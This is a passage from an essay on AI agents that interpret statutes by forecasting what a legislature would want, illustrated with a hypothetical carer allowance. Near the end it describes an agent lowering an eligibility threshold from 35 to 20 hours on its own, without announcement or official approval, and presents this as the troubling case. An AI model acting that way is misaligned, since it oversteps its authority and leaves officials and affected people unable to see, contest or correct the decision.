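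Estimates of the enacting legislature's preferences are harder to check. The Congress of 1974 can't vote again, so no later event can show whether it would have chosen 35 hours. Researchers could hide one clause of an old statute and ask a model to reconstruct it from the debates, but the test would work only if the model hadn't seen the clause in training. Even then, success with clauses that Congress wrote wouldn't prove much about the model's accuracy on questions Congress never considered.

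Simulation might help with the theory. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a summary of their research, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest that their tools could extend Eskridge's work and Ferejohn and Weingast's model of judges who anticipate Congress. Researchers could run thousands of cases through simulated judges with different rules and compare the results. That would show what follows from each rule, given assumptions about what the chambers want, but not whether those assumptions are true.

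### Does anticipating a legislature take over its job?

The main objection is that if an agent pays carers at 20 hours because it expects that Congress would approve, people gain a right to public money that no legislature clearly gave them. Congress may then never debate the matter, because the agent has removed the pressure to do so. Farber valued *TVA v. Hill* because the Court's ruling had the opposite effect and made Congress itself decide about the dam.

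Kolt and colleagues add that law may lose legitimacy if people no longer make it through their own processes, or if AI systems can't meet the public's demands for openness and explanation. They suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and ensuring that people can still make the important legal decisions. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that it will be harder to make AI agents respect the law once they also become "producers of legal doctrine". Some earlier advocates of teaching law to AI systems wanted the systems to learn from law as evidence of what a society values, but wanted only people to make new law.

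Legislators might also change their behaviour if agencies' software searched the record for signs of what Congress wanted. A committee chair could try to influence thousands of benefit decisions by adding a paragraph to a report, which is much easier than passing a bill. Elhauge's limits would block most such attempts if the software followed them.

The argument for anticipation is that the woman who cares for her father needs an answer, and if the agent refuses to estimate what Congress wants, that answer will depend on something else, such as a caseworker's opinion or a tendency in the model's training. Following the Congress of 1974 doesn't help, because it didn't vote on a number of hours either. The text still limits the agent's choice, as it does a judge's, and Congress can replace either one's reading.

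An AI agent might make it easier for Congress to decide. Hundreds of caseworkers may follow different readings without anyone knowing, but an agency could publish its agent's reading with the reasons, the number of people affected and the cost. Members of Congress would then know what they would leave in place by doing nothing.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how the forecast is used. Suppose the agent advises an official, who announces that "substantial care" will mean 20 hours, cites the 2021 amendment and invites comments. The official's choice is contestable, but carers and members of Congress know who is responsible for it. If the agent instead found the amendment and lowered the threshold from 35 hours to 20 by itself, thousands of people would gain an allowance without any announcement, and they could lose it the same way after the next election.
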